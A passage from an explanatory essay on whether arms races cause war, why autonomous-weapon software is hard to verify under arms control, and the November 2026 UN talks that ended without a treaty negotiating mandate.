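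| Study | Disputes after an arms race that led to war | Other disputes that led to war |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace (1979) | 23 of 28 (82 percent) | 3 of 71 (4 percent) |
| Diehl (1983) | 3 of 12 (25 percent) | 10 of 74 (14 percent) |

Diehl's gap is small enough to be due to chance. Susan Sample reanalysed the evidence in the 1990s and concluded that arms races did make disputes more likely to escalate. In later work, she found this link in disputes before the Second World War but not in those after it, perhaps because nuclear weapons made the major powers more careful.

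Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, replied that the argument needed better theory and better tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. An arms race might cause war directly by frightening one side into attacking, or indirectly by producing weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first. The link would be spurious if hostility caused both the race and the war.

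Hostility between rivals could make arms races look more dangerous than they are. Suppose there are 100 disputes between old rivals, of which 20 percent lead to war, and 100 between other countries, of which 5 percent do. Arms races precede 60 of the rivals' disputes and 10 of the others, but don't affect whether any dispute leads to war. About 18 percent of the disputes after a race will still lead to war, compared with about 10 percent of the rest. In 2011 Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that arms races happen mostly between long-standing rivals. Researchers still disagree about how much of the danger comes from the race itself.

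These studies also provide little evidence about software, because they measure races by military spending, which may barely change when one side's drones get much better. The indirect route to war is most relevant to autonomy, and it depends on which weapons the race produces. A race in jam-resistant short-range drones could give both sides less reason to strike first, while a race in weapons that destroy parked aircraft could give them more.

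### Why is software hard to inspect?

In a 2023 article in the journal *International Organization*, Vaynman and Volpe explain why states have managed to limit some technologies with civilian uses but not others. They focus on how easily an inspector can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. They doubt that inspectors could check limits on military AI without seeing secrets.

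Inspectors need little access when military uses of a technology are easy to recognise. A satellite can count missile silos without revealing what happens in a country's factories. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look much more closely, but inspection can still work if the technology is confined to a few places. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, but international inspectors can monitor a handful of enrichment plants without seeing the rest of a country's industry.

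Arms control is hardest when military and civilian uses look alike and the technology is widespread, as with AI. To check that a drone's vision software cannot select human targets, an inspector might need to see the program, its training data and how it connects to other weapons, all of which would help an enemy fool the software.

Inspecting a weapon's software might not achieve much because, as Altmann and Sauer point out, a state could change it back within minutes of the inspectors leaving. They propose checking records after a weapon has been used. A treaty would require human control over selecting and attacking targets, and each weapon would carry a "glass box" that securely recorded its sensor data and its exchanges with human operators. If another member suspected a violation, it could ask for the records, and the accused state would give them in encrypted form to an international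 organisation.

This avoids exposing software in peacetime, but it has weaknesses. An attack drone usually destroys itself, so it would have to transmit its records first, and jamming could prevent that. A record might show that an operator pressed a button but not whether the operator had time to look at the target. A state at war could also refuse to cooperate. The boxes would reveal only how weapons had been used, so a state could still develop a fully autonomous mode and keep it ready for war.

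Altmann and Sauer also considered an agreement among the leading military powers to keep swarms apart or to exclude targets such as nuclear weapons. They doubted that any state with autonomous weapons would give up so much capability. Limits on where drones may fly, at least, would still be easier to check than a ban.

### The UN talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people without banning lasers for other purposes, and Altmann and Sauer hoped for a similar rule on autonomous weapons. But the convention's decisions require consensus, so any member can block them.

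The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, did not agree to negotiate a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots campaign counts 98 governments in favour of one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russia, the United States and Israel were among those opposed. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary rules, while Russia said the existing laws of war already covered autonomous weapons.

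*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a treaty supporter, describes how the text got weaker during the last night of negotiations. At about 2 a.m., negotiators were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

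The final decision gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. Members will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. As the conference ended, the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Farge that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

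Two years is a long time in a field where Russia's lead in fibre-optic drones lasted less than a year. The talks are also mainly about protecting civilians and keeping humans responsible for killing, so even a binding treaty might do little about first-strike advantages. A strict requirement for human control would help crisis stability somewhat by stopping two swarms from starting a battle before anyone could intervene.

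Some observers want willing states to write a treaty outside the convention, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. That would remove Russia's veto but would not bind Russia. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the earlier treaties. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia or its ally Belarus, decided to leave the landmine treaty because they thought they might need mines to defend themselves.
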